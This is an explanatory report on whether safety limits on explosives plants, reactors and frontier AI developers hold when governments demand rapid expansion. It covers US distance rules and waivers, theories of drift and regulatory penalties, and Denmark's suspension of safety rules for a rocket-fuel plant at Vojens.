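# Whether Safety Limits on Hazardous Technology Hold When Governments Demand Rapid Expansion

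## What safety limits are and how governments press on them

A safety limit is a number or condition that caps the danger of an operation, such as how many pounds of explosive a building may hold, how high the pressure in a reactor may go, or how capable an AI system may become before its developer has to add safeguards. Explosives works, reactors, chemical plants and the companies that build the most advanced AI systems ("frontier" developers) all operate under such limits. Governments write many of them, but they also want the output, and sometimes want a great deal of it quickly because of a war, a shortage or a race with a rival. A scale-up is a rapid rise in output that a government orders, buys, funds or sets a deadline for. Because a limit on hazard very often limits production too, a scale-up puts pressure on it, and the outcome may then depend heavily on who wrote the limit and who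 can change it.

### Who writes a limit and who can change it

A licensed limit is a safety condition that a public authority attaches to a licence, permit or authorisation and can enforce. Power reactors are the clearest case. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses them, and its rules in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) define safety limits as bounds on the process variables that matter most for keeping radioactivity behind physical barriers. If a plant exceeds a limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and review what happened. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from NRC training material, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so that pressure becomes the limit. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013), a guide from the advocacy group Union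 of Concerned Scientists, adds that these limits appear in an appendix to the operating licence and that the operator cannot restart after a breach without formal NRC authorisation.

When the government is the customer, it can write a safety standard into the purchase contract. For example, companies that handle explosives for the US military must follow a contractors' safety manual under *Safety Precautions for Ammunition and Explosives* (2023), a contract clause from the Pentagon's purchasing rules (DFARS). If the contracting officer, who runs the purchase, tells a company that it has violated the manual, the company has 30 days to correct the violation unless the officer sets another period. If it fails, the officer may issue a binding order to stop work until the company meets the conditions. The company bears the cost, and its delivery date does not change unless the officer later finds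 that it had complied.

That clause is strong on paper, but the buyer that imposes it may also waive the manual's mandatory requirements before awarding a contract. DFARS PGI's *PGI 223.370-4 Procedures* requires the responsible explosives safety staff and the head of the contracting activity to approve the waiver. The Army's version, AFARS's *5123.370-4 Procedures*, allows that head to delegate the approval. A military buyer comes close to having a dual mandate, in which one body must both promote an activity and police its safety.

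A self-imposed limit is one that an operator or developer sets for itself and can change on its own. An explosives plant that keeps 30,000 lb in a building approved for 50,000 lb has such a limit, and its manager can lift it at any time. AI developers' published safety frameworks, which specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, are also self-imposed limits. So is any pause pledge, a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards are inadequate.

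Real arrangements do not fit these definitions neatly, since a licence can leave its holder a good deal of judgment. In Britain, *Occupied Buildings* (2022), guidance from the defence explosives regulator (DOSR), covers support staff who work in an office closer to the explosives than the prescribed distance. The licensee decides whether to accept the greater risk, and the guidance describes the information the licensee should hold to support that decision.

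### One limit in numbers

For explosives, the limit that protects the neighbours is a distance:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the distance in feet, W is the net weight of explosive in pounds, and K is a factor that expresses how much risk people at that distance may bear. The formula uses a cube root because a blast spreads through a volume, so eight times the explosive produces the same pressure at twice the distance. For inhabited buildings, K is usually 40. At that value, 10,000 lb requires about 862 ft and 20,000 lb about 1,086 ft, so doubling the stock requires 26% more distance.

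The formula does give those two figures, but they are mostly wrong for a real plant. The current US military standard, the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), also requires protection from flying fragments. Between 451 and 30,000 lb, the fragment hazard determines the minimum distance, which is 1,250 ft by default throughout that range. Only bare explosives in the open use the formula alone. The table gives the board's default distances for explosives that can detonate all at once, in an ordinary building rather than an earth-covered magazine.

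| Explosive in the building (lb) | Formula with K = 40 (ft) | Required distance to a house (ft) | To a public road with moderate traffic (ft) | To the next work building, behind a barricade (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 862 | 1,250 | 750 | 194 |
| 20,000 | 1,086 | 1,250 | 750 | 244 |
| 50,000 | 1,474 | 1,474 | 884 | 332 |
| 100,000 | 1,857 | 1,857 | 1,114 | 418 |
| 200,000 | 2,339 | 2,770 | 1,662 | 526 |

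A plant that goes from 10,000 to 20,000 lb therefore needs no extra distance to the nearest house. The required distance increases by the textbook 26% from 50,000 to 100,000 lb, and by 49% from 100,000 to 200,000 lb because K rises from 40 towards 50. The land area grows faster than the distance. A circle with a radius of 1,474 ft covers about 157 acres, and one with a radius of 1,857 ft covers about 249.

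An explosion can still cause harm at every one of these distances. At the distance for houses, the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board expects damage worth about 5% of the cost of replacing an ordinary building, and at K = 40 it puts the chance of breakage at 85% for small windows facing the blast and 100% for larger ones. Workers get far less protection than neighbours. At the barricaded distance in the last column, the next building would be almost totally destroyed, and the people in it would face severe injury or death. The main purpose of that spacing is to keep one explosion from setting off another. Ralph Stuck, safety chief of the Army command that runs 17 US arsenals, depots and ammunition plants, says in *Name of the game*, an article from the military's news service DVIDS, that safety is "not the elimination of all risk" but a level of risk that someone has judged acceptable.

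### What a plant on a fixed site can do

Suppose a plant has 50,000 lb of explosive in one building, the nearest house is 1,474 ft away, which is the minimum distance allowed, and the government wants twice the output. If that means doubling the explosive in the building, the house is 383 ft too close.

It can buy land, including the house, or put up another building with its own 50,000 lb, at least 332 ft from the first and behind a barricade. The new building also needs to be 1,474 ft from the nearest house, so it has to go on the far side of the site, if there is room. Both options take time, which is short during a scale-up.

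Working in smaller batches is a quicker way to expand. The limit applies to the explosive present at one moment, so a plant that runs two shifts and ships each batch before starting the next can double its output under the same 50,000 lb limit. It can also divide the stock with barriers. If the barriers meet the board's design rules, or tests show that one stack will not set off the next, the plant counts only the stack that needs the greatest distance. Otherwise it must add all the stacks together. Small batches fit the rule at the top of the board's web page, DENIX's *Department of Defense Explosives Safety*, which is to expose the fewest people to the least explosive for the shortest time. But they also require more handling and more movements, and they keep the plant within the limit only if somebody tracks how much explosive is present.

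The remaining option is to raise the limit. Keeping 100,000 lb at 1,474 ft means accepting a K of about 32 instead of 40, and the board's tables show roughly how that would affect the house. At K = 40, the blast reaches it at 1.2 pounds per square inch. At K = 30, the pressure is 1.7 pounds per square inch and the expected damage is about 10% of replacement cost, double the figure at K = 40.

US military rules let officials openly approve exceptions to explosives safety limits. For "strategic or compelling operational requirements", an official of the right rank may grant a waiver, which allows a temporary deviation, generally for no more than five years, or an exemption, which allows long-term noncompliance. Whoever signs must acknowledge the added risk, and the record must include the number of people exposed and the planned correction. According to DVIDS, the Army has its own form for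 this, the Deviation Approval and Risk Acceptance Document. New construction that violates the required safety distances needs the signature of the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, and the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board does not accept a promise to evacuate people or store less explosive in place of that signature. Sites that cannot meet the distances may also use a risk-based route, which has its own conditions. The drafters clearly expected that military needs would sometimes override the limits, since they wrote that the standards are "not intended to be so rigid" as to keep the armed forces from their missions.

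### How a government pushes

Some forms of government pressure raise demand without changing the safety rule. A priority order requires a firm to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other business; in the United States, the Defense Production Act authorizes such orders. A large contract gives a firm a financial reason to hire and build faster. A deadline rules out slow options, such as buying land. A threat to exclude a supplier from government work means the supplier could lose business by refusing. The threat can also put direct pressure on a limit the supplier set for itself, because the supplier can relax it. One such limit is a use restriction, a contract or policy term that forbids certain uses of an AI system.

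Governments can also target the rule or the people who enforce it. An exemption is a legal decision that a rule does not apply to a named project, substance or body. A change of regulator moves the activity to an authority with different rules or a greater interest in what the activity produces. Cuts to inspection leave the limits unchanged but make breaches less likely to be noticed. A government can use several of these methods at once, often without needing to mention safety.

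### Five outcomes

The plant with 50,000 lb and a house at 1,474 ft can serve to define what may happen next.

- The limit holds. The building never contains more than 50,000 lb, and the plant meets the order in some other way, or delivers late.
- The authority openly relaxes the limit. An official signs a document that allows 100,000 lb at the same distance, and anyone with access to the file can see who signed and why.
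- The government or the firm bypasses the limit, by moving the work to a different authority or legal route so that the original limit no longer governs it. The purchasing rules contain one possible route. For work on a government-owned installation, DFARS policy lets the contracting officer replace the contractors' manual with the installation's own explosives rules. Those may be just as strict, so a bypass has to be judged by what the new rules require.
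- The plant breaches the limit through drift, a gradual and often unrecorded move of daily practice away from the written rule. The sign on the door still reads 50,000 lb. But a loaded truck now waits against the wall most afternoons, close enough to go up with the building, and nobody adds its cargo to the total as the standard requires.
- The limit holds at each site while the total hazard grows. The government pays for a second plant in another county, also with 50,000 lb and also 1,474 ft from the nearest house. Both comply. Twice as many places can now explode, and more people live near one.

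The last outcome is easy to miss because an inspector who visits either plant will find nothing wrong. Drift is also hard to see, because it leaves few documents and what is known about it tends to come from investigations after serious failures. Open relaxation leaves the most documents, so it will look more common than it is in any survey that relies on published records.

### What has to be shown

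Assessing any limit under a scale-up means finding out both which of the five outcomes followed and whether people were in more danger afterwards. These questions need different evidence, and answering the first does not answer the second.

Relaxing a safety limit does not necessarily mean greater danger. A 1997 Federal Register notice says that the US explosives safety board, which originated in a 1928 instruction from Congress, periodically revises its standard to reflect new science and experience. Some revisions will shorten distances that were longer than necessary. The current standard also allows distances under 1,250 ft where a structural analysis supports them, because the building then provides the protection that distance did before. The minimum drops to 900 ft where few people live nearby and the stock is no more than 11,400 lb. This case is less clear, because each neighbour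 may bear more risk, although there are fewer neighbours. An official who signs a waiver, by contrast, concedes that the risk has gone up, though the size of the increase still has to be calculated.

An accident during a scale-up does not prove that the scale-up caused it. Explosives plants also blow up when orders are low, so a full order book would not by itself explain an explosion such as the one at Accurate Energetic Systems in Tennessee in 2025. If output doubles and the accident rate per ton stays the same, the number of accidents doubles even if every safety limit holds. To blame the scale-up, investigators would have to show that the accident rate rose, or that the order led to a particular change in practice and that this change caused the explosion.

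An accident-free record also proves little about whether a plant keeps to its limits. A distance limit of this kind restricts how many people an explosion can hurt, but it does not prevent the explosion. A plant can hold twice its permitted weight of explosives for years without an accident, and a plant that complies with every quantity and distance limit can still lose a building and its crew.

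## Why limits might fail or hold: the theories and their predictions

Accident records are weak evidence of compliance, so anyone studying a scale-up needs theories that suggest what else to look for. Economists, sociologists and safety scientists have proposed several reasons why people abandon a rule under pressure and why they might keep to it. Few of them were thinking about governments that demand rapid expansion. One theory comes from work on inflation and another from the loss of a space shuttle, so applying them to an explosives plant or an AI developer takes some inference.

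### Promises that stop being the best choice

A government can sincerely promise to keep a limit and still have good reason to break the promise later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that is best when a government announces it is no longer best when the government has to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build the dams, people expect it to protect their houses once they are standing, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the dams.

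In the two-period version of their model, the government chooses policies p1 and p2, people make decisions x1 and x2, and S measures how well society does. X1 and X2 are the rules that link people's decisions to the policies and to what they did before. People settle x1 before the government carries out p2, but they have p2 in mind when they do it. A government that waits for the second period and then picks the best p2 solves

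∂S/∂x2 · ∂X2/∂p2 + ∂S/∂p2 = 0

A government that could bind itself at the start would solve

∂S/∂x2 · ∂X2/∂p2 + ∂S/∂p2 + ∂X1/∂p2 · (∂S/∂x1 + ∂S/∂x2 · ∂X2/∂x1) = 0

The extra term is the effect of the expected second policy on people's first decision. By the second period, people have already made that decision, so the government has no reason to count the effect. The two answers agree only if people's first decision does not depend on p2, or if changing that decision would not affect S.

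The same thing can happen to the plant with 50,000 lb of explosive and a house at 1,474 ft. In peacetime the government announces that it will never allow more explosive. An owner who believes this buys spare land in case a large order comes, but one who expects the government to relax the limit in a war saves the money. In the second case there is no spare land when war comes, and relaxing the limit is the quickest way to get the shells. The limit then fails partly because the owner expected it to, even though the owner and the government both acted sensibly.

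Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to follow simple rules that are hard to change "in all but emergency situations", perhaps with a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. They blamed discretion itself rather than "stupid or evil" policymakers. But governments often justify a scale-up by declaring an emergency, so the emergency exception weakens the remedy when a safety limit most needs it.

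A limit can be relaxed without breaking a promise, however. The theory allows for a policy that specifies in advance what will happen if a war breaks out, and the waiver procedure in the US explosives standard is similar. Officials who follow it are arguably carrying out the original plan, even though the limit goes up. An AI developer's pledge to pause is more vulnerable, because the developer makes it when a pause is far off and requires little sacrifice, and can rewrite it on its own when pausing would require a large one.

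### Counting output but not care

A contract that pays for output can reduce safety without anyone touching a limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Applied to a plant that has to produce and to take care, pay in their model is a fixed sum plus a bonus for whatever the employer can measure:

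pay = β + α₁ × (measured output) + α₂ × (measured care)

Effort spent on one task leaves less for the other. If nobody can measure care, the bonus on care (α₂) is zero, and any bonus on output draws effort away from care. The best contract may then be a flat wage, with the bonus on output (α₁) also set to zero. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on every task that competes with it for effort.

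A government that wants a scale-up strengthens the reward for output. Tons and megawatts are much easier to count than sweeping up spilled powder or stopping the line because something smells wrong, and neglect of those tasks seldom shows because accidents are rare. Maintenance and housekeeping are therefore likely to suffer before a limit that somebody measures and records. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that good monitoring can remove the problem, which suggests that cutting inspections does more damage during a scale-up than in quiet times. They also cite work by Laffont and Tirole that connects concern for quality with cost-plus contracts, under which the buyer reimburses the supplier's costs. A supplier on such terms gains less by skimping on quality, although it may still face a deadline.

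The article also concludes that each task should belong to one worker, and that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. If the same reasoning applies to public bodies, an agency with a dual mandate, such as the US Atomic Energy Commission, combines two kinds of task that should be separate. Congress can measure the agency's output more easily than the accidents it prevents, so when demand rises, staff will tend to put their effort into output. Splitting the agency would remove this competition for staff effort, but the new regulator might know much less about what happens inside the plants.

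### How practice moves away from the rule

A plant can drift past a safety limit without anyone deciding to break it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described daily work as movement within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and the point where the work stops being safe. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save effort, so the work moves towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while they last.

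Crossing that edge usually has no visible result. A hazardous plant has several defences, so when one fails the others still hold and work goes on as before. Whether a shortcut is dangerous also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, which nobody can see. Rasmussen used the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge as his example. Different people had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, docking and crew schedules, each for a local reason, and those decisions together set up the accident. Once that has happened, an ordinary slip is enough to cause an accident, and Rasmussen thought that if one slip were prevented, another would very likely cause it instead.

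Rasmussen wrote about commercial competition, but a government deadline should push in the same direction as cost pressure. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift under pressure for better performance. The simulation supports the logic of the mechanism but does not measure how many real plants behave this way.

He also gave a reason to be cautious about accident inquiries. Workers never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear plants, and their workload often makes it quite rational to depart from them. Investigators can therefore find a broken rule after almost any accident, whether or not a scale-up contributed to it.

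*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a different kind of drift, which Vaughan, a sociologist, found by studying the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when the rubber O-rings sealing a booster joint failed. The presidential commission found that managers under schedule pressure had violated NASA's own rules, and Vaughan at first mistook the case for misconduct too. She then checked three of the most controversial decisions against her sources, which included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and found that all three had complied with the rules.

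The same sequence had repeated for years. Engineers found damage to the O-rings after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, set a standard for how much damage they could tolerate, and recorded the result as an acceptable risk. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also added a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept coming back. Each safe return made the last decision a precedent, and over time the engineers accepted more damage. In 1985 NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters, but the project manager waived it for every remaining flight before Challenger. Each waiver was a document signed after an extra review. Vaughan calls this pattern the normalisation of deviance.

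Production pressure affected the engineers as well as the managers. Both groups regarded compromise between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of engineering, and they had agreed about the O-rings until the night before the launch. One manager told Vaughan about the effect of the rising launch rate: "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." Managers at the top also saw little of the detail, because day-long arguments and thick packages of charts at the lowest level of review had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached them. NASA's external safety regulators were independent of the agency, but this did not help much because they inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

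The shuttle case makes drift harder to distinguish from open relaxation, because officials signed off on each step but nobody had to approve the total change. A researcher who finds a complete file of waivers should therefore work out their combined effect before concluding that the authority knowingly relaxed the limit.

### Organisations that stay safe under pressure

Some organisations do dangerous work at speed and have few accidents. In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they later called high-reliability organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* lists the first three as the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. The researchers credited such organisations with technical expertise, close attention to small problems, a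 high priority on safety and stable technical processes.

The carriers are the most relevant to a scale-up, because a plant that expands quickly has to take on many new people. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts noted that the Navy performs very well with a young and largely inexperienced crew. Half of the officers leave each year, and a ship has to rebuild its working routines from scratch about every eighteen months. Air traffic control and the electrical utilities, by contrast, depend on long training and stable teams. So hiring many new workers quickly need not make a plant unsafe if the organisation is built around training them. The carriers are weaker evidence that a plant can stay safe while also changing its process or equipment, because the researchers thought stable processes also mattered.

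Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. The improvement must be real, but the figures are not adjusted for how many aircraft flew, and aircraft got better over those sixty years. The Berkeley team also picked organisations that already had few accidents, so their work shows that high tempo and safety can go together, but not how many organisations tried the same methods and failed.

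### What a breach costs

Penalties are a more direct way to make a limit hold. Suppose a plant can earn an extra $12m in a year by breaching its limit, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined $3m. The expected penalty is 0.10 × $3m = $0.3m, so the breach is worth $11.7m on average. Hiring more inspectors would not change the decision, because even a plant certain to be caught would pay $3m and come out $9m ahead. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $120m to make the breach unprofitable on average.

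If the penalty is instead a stop order that shuts the plant for six months, and the plant normally earns $60m a year, the order costs the firm $30m and the expected penalty is 0.10 × $30m = $3m. That is ten times the expected penalty from the fine but only a quarter of the gain from breaching the limit, so a firm that cares only about money would still breach it. With a stop order, however, frequent enough inspection could deter the firm.

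| Chance of detection | Expected cost of the $3m fine | Expected cost of the six-month stop order | Does the stop order outweigh the $12m gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.3m | $3m | No |
| 25% | $0.75m | $7.5m | No |
| 40% | $1.2m | $12m | Break-even |
| 60% | $1.8m | $18m | Yes |
| 100% | $3m | $30m | Yes |

A stop order also costs the firm more during a scale-up because the firm's output becomes more valuable, while a fine fixed by statute stays the same.

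The calculation assumes that the company bears the loss, as it does under the Pentagon's explosives clause. If the government reimburses an idle plant, the penalty largely disappears. The calculation also assumes that officials would issue the order. If they issued it for only one in ten of the breaches they detect, the expected penalty would be 0.10 × 0.10 × $30m = $0.3m, the same as for the fine. They have reason to hesitate, because the order stops the output the government wants. Threatening to close the plant is the best policy before a breach, but closing it may not be the best policy afterward. The same time inconsistency undermines the limit itself.

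In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite addressed this credibility problem. A regulator whose only real power is to withdraw a licence often cannot use it, because withdrawal is too drastic for all but extraordinary offences, and firms know that. They proposed a ladder of sanctions, drawn as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. The regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, imposes a civil penalty, prosecutes, shuts the plant or suspends its licence, and finally revokes the licence permanently. It moves up the ladder when the firm resists and back down when the firm cooperates. Because each step is small enough for the regulator to take, the firm has reason to expect the next one. Stalling for a better deal also stops being worthwhile, because it moves the firm up the ladder.

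The two authors held that most companies obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, without doing the calculation in the table, and that heavy punishment can destroy this goodwill. But they also expected firms to exploit pure self-regulation whenever money is the motive, which suggests that limits a company sets and polices itself may not hold.

The evidence for the ladder is weaker than the argument for it. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite described a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that one group had enormous powers, such as stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. He added that the data could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. A power may go unused because firms comply out of fear of it, or because the agency is afraid to use it. Braithwaite also concedes on his website that poor countries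 struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. A rich country that depends on a single explosives plant may be in a similar position.

### The government as a customer

A government that buys from a plant loses supply when the plant explodes, so it has its own reason to keep the limit. The strength of that reason depends on how the expected loss compares with the extra output. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, a plant makes 12,000 tons a year, and breaching its limit would add 10%, or 1,200 tons. The breach raises the yearly chance of an explosion by one percentage point, and after an explosion the plant would lose a year of normal output. The expected loss is 0.01 × 12,000 = 120 tons, a tenth of the gain. A buyer who counted only tons would accept the breach unless it added more than ten percentage points to the risk.

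The balance shifts if the plant is hard to replace. When rebuilding takes five years and nobody else can make the product, an explosion reduces output by 60,000 tons, and an extra risk of two percentage points is enough to cancel the gain. The buyer therefore has more reason to protect a sole supplier than one plant among many, and more reason to support some limits than others. The spacing between work buildings matters a great deal to the buyer because it keeps one explosion from destroying the whole plant. The distance to the nearest house does not affect output, so the people who live there have to rely on someone other than the buyer for protection.

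### When relaxing a limit is the right decision

Keeping a limit can also lead to deaths. If an army runs out of shells because a plant kept to its limit of 50,000 lb per building, the deaths of soldiers that result should be weighed against the added safety of the plant's neighbours. Some AI developers make the related argument that one developer's restraint achieves little if its rivals carry on. The reasoning is sound in principle, but it requires estimates of how much harm the limit prevents and how much the delay causes. In a scale-up, the people who estimate the harm from delay usually want the output, so their estimate deserves at least as much scrutiny as the estimate of harm prevented.

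Some limits are stricter than the hazard requires. The explosives rules, for example, allow a stronger building in place of distance. Rasmussen suggested that working close to a clearly visible boundary may be safer than keeping a very large margin, because people under pressure reduce large margins unpredictably. He thought they would also adapt to a wider margin in ways that cancel much of its benefit. On that view, a government could sometimes replace a large margin that people ignore with a smaller one that they understand, without reducing safety.

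If owners see the government relax a limit once, they may expect it to do so again and stop buying spare land. Even if the first relaxation harms nobody that year, it could make the next one harder to refuse. A calculation for a single plant leaves out this effect.

### Five predictions

These theories lead to five predictions that records can test, though each test has a way of going wrong.

1. **Limits fail more often where the enforcer also wants the output.** The fair comparison is between similar limits on similar work, one under an independent regulator and one under a body with a dual mandate. A simple count of failures would mislead if governments give the most urgent and dangerous work to the bodies with dual mandates.

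2. **Self-imposed limits give way before licensed ones.** The order of events matters here, in an industry that has both. A firm's own limit may also be the stricter of the two, in which case rising output would reach it first, whoever had written it.

3. **Breaches come to light late.** The measure is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery, along with whether an inspector or an accident revealed it. Breaches that nobody ever discovers are missing from the records, so the true delay is probably longer than the recorded one.

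4. **Limits backed by a stop order hold better.** This should be true mainly where inspectors have a good chance of detecting a breach, the company bears the cost of stopping, and officials have shown that they will use the power. If firms breach such limits as often as those backed by small fines, the prediction is wrong.

5. **Some relaxations bring no rise in harm.** One well-documented case would be enough to confirm this, so it is the easiest of the five to satisfy and does not indicate how common such cases are. The evidence has to be a rate of harm per unit of output over a long period, or an engineering analysis.

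## Emergency laws and exemption clauses: what governments may set aside

A government that wants to relax a limit openly usually needs a legal power to do it, and most such powers are public. Denmark has used a new power to suspend rules for a single rocket-fuel factory. The European Union has agreed to set deadlines for the authorities that issue permits for defence plants, and the US president has exempted chemical plants from pollution limits under a much older law. The US Department of Energy can also authorise some test reactors outside the NRC's licensing system, and the EU has postponed some duties under its AI Act.

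### A Danish law for one project at a time

In September 2025 Denmark passed an act covering construction projects and operations that serve an essential defence or civil preparedness purpose (*Lov om bygge- og anlægsprojekter samt driftsaktiviteter med væsentlige nationale forsvarsformål*, Retsinformation). Section 2 allows a minister to issue an order for one specific project. The order may transfer powers from other ministers or authorities, set aside other named legislation wholly or partly, and remove the right of administrative appeal. The minister must first negotiate with the defence minister or the minister for preparedness, and may use the power only where the project's purpose requires it. Anyone who wants to challenge a decision made under the transferred powers can still go to court, but only within six months.

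Under Section 3, which covers confidential projects, a minister may depart from legal duties and private rights without a public order if the defence or preparedness minister judges that national security makes this necessary. Such an exemption might leave no public record.

The act lapses on 31 December 2028. But it continues to apply to any project that began before then, so an exemption that a minister has already granted does not expire on that date.

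The act lets ministers depart from substantive rules as well as procedural ones, and the order for the rocket-fuel plant suspends several substantive safety rules. Some lawyers read the act more narrowly. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *The top trend in Denmark* (2026) that ministers can depart only from procedural rules and that all substantive requirements on safety, chemicals and the environment still apply.

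### What the order for Vojens suspends

The plant belongs to Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the Flamingo cruise missile. The plant will produce solid rocket propellant near Skrydstrup Air Base, outside Vojens, where Russian attacks are less likely to stop production. The order, published by Retsinformation as *Bekendtgørelse om fravigelse af visse regler vedrørende produktion af enheder*, took effect on 10 November 2025. It names Fire Point's Danish subsidiary and three addresses, and it covers only propellant made with one type of ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen the fuel needs to burn.

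The Danish broadcaster DR counted more than 20 rules and laws in the draft, according to *Denmark allowed the government to ignore laws*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The table lists those that matter most for safety and the environment.

| Subject of the rule | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| The Building Act | Set aside permanently |
| Equipment for use in explosive atmospheres | Set aside permanently |
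| Assessment of effects on protected habitats and species | Set aside permanently |
| Environmental approval | Set aside temporarily |
| Flammable solids and liquids, and fire inspection | Set aside temporarily |
| Storage of chlorates and perchlorates | Set aside temporarily |
| Control of major accidents with dangerous substances | Set aside temporarily |
| Classification of areas where an explosion could occur | Set aside temporarily |
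| Safety and health parts of the building code | Set aside temporarily |
| Most of the Working Environment Act | Set aside temporarily |
| General duties on safe work, equipment and substances | Still in force |
| Labour inspectors' powers, and penalties | Still in force |

The major-accident rules put the EU's Seveso directive into Danish law. They normally require a site with large stocks of dangerous substances to show the authorities how it will prevent a disaster and limit the damage.

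Labour inspectors can still visit the plant, and Danish law allows them to stop work that puts people in imminent danger. But the union Dansk Metal objected to the draft in its *Høring over udkast bekendtgørelse om fravigelse af visse regler* (2025), pointing out that inspectors would keep their powers but lose nearly all the provisions they could enforce. This objection is serious because an inspector who thinks a mixing room is unsafe now has to argue from a general duty instead of citing a detailed rule.

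The waivers called temporary set no fixed date by which the company must comply. It must keep working towards compliance and tell the responsible authority when it meets a suspended rule. The authority may enforce that rule from then on, which stops the company from slipping back. The business minister can withdraw a temporary waiver at any time and had to review all of them before 1 October 2026. Production is now due to begin in late 2027, so the review was due more than a year before inspectors could see the plant in operation.

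The minister also has a dual mandate. Morten Bødskov, who signed the order as business minister, had promoted the plant two months earlier in a press release from the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, *First Ukrainian defense company establishes production in Denmark*. The release also recorded 500 million kroner of public money to speed up Ukrainian arms production in Denmark. The order lets the business minister take over the municipality's powers in matters that concern the company.

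A second order from the same day shows that ministers can use the act with more restraint. Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om gennemførelse af et bygge- og anlægsprojekt* covers an ammunition factory at Elling in northern Jutland. The defence minister set aside large parts of planning, nature, heritage and environmental law, and allowed only himself to appeal against other authorities' decisions under those laws. But he did not set aside the Working Environment Act or the major-accident rules.

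### The Danish argument

The government defended the act as a way to save time. Poulsen (2025), in *Troels Lund Poulsens tale ved 1. behandling af forslag til lov*, told parliament as defence minister that the armed forces had to plan exercises almost a year ahead because they needed permission from four or five public authorities. The act carried out an agreement between nine parties, according to the notes to the bill published by the Danish parliament, Folketinget. In a letter on Folketinget's website, the employment minister later defended the suspension of workplace rules on the grounds that Ukraine's war effort and Danish security required the factory very quickly.

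Some legal scholars accepted the need for speed but not the scale of the waivers. UNN quoted Frederik Waage, a professor of administrative law, who had expected one or two departures from environmental and planning law for each project and was surprised to find more than 20. Kristoffer Badse of the legal think tank Justitia suspected that the government had made more exceptions than it needed. Theresa Scavenius, an independent member of parliament, tried to narrow the act before it passed. Her *Ændringsforslag til 3. behandling af Forslag til lov om bygge- og anlægsprojekter* (Scavenius, 2025) proposed to keep the right of appeal and to stop ministers from overriding decisions that public bodies had already made. The final act includes neither change.

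The Danish Business Authority, which drafted the order, said it had aimed at areas where "formal permits and process requirements" made it hard to build quickly. UNITED24 Media's *Denmark Clears Legal Path for Ukraine’s Critical Missile Fuel Factory* reported the statement, along with the assurance that the plant would fully meet safety, health and environmental standards over time. The Authority's description fits environmental approval and planning, but the critics are right that it does not fit the rules on storing perchlorate or on equipment for explosive atmospheres, which govern how people handle dangerous material.

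### The building that could not be used

The government first expected production to start on 1 December 2025, according to a confidential email obtained by DR and described in DK Havenergi's *Ukrainian company to produce rocket fuel in Denmark* (2025). On that day the company only broke ground, according to a photo caption in B.T.'s *Ukrainsk produktion af raketbrændstof i Danmark er forsinket* (2026). By then the target for starting production was 2026.

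On 19 August 2026 Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, announced that the company's Danish plant would be delayed again, to the end of 2027. Fire Point had planned to convert a building it had bought, but the building did not meet the safety requirements for making solid propellant, so the company has to build a new one. The cost has risen from €50 million to more than €150 million, a figure Terekh called "very rough", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Flamingo missile maker’s new Danish plant delayed to 2027* (2026), which drew on reporting by Euractiv. The Danish Business Authority confirmed that safety requirements prevented the company from using the building, according to NV's *Fire Point delays Denmark rocket fuel plant until 2027*, which also drew on Euractiv.

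The government suspended more than 20 rules, but the plant still could not open on time for safety reasons. The news reports do not identify the requirement that the building failed. It may have come from the law on explosives, which is not on the order's list of waivers. If so, the limit held because the government had not waived it. The Business Authority said that the plant still needed permits to store explosives and had to meet requirements for transporting the fuel safely, according to *Fire Point plant in Denmark to launch a year later*.

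Safety may not be the only cause of the delay. In May 2026 Fire Point's co-owner Denys Shtilerman told the Financial Times that the construction contract was on hold because of controversy around the company. Kyiv Independent's *Denmark denies 'put on ice' claims made by Fire Point majority owner* reported that the Danish government denied the project had stopped. The explanation that the building caused the delay is better supported, since both the company and the Danish agency gave it.

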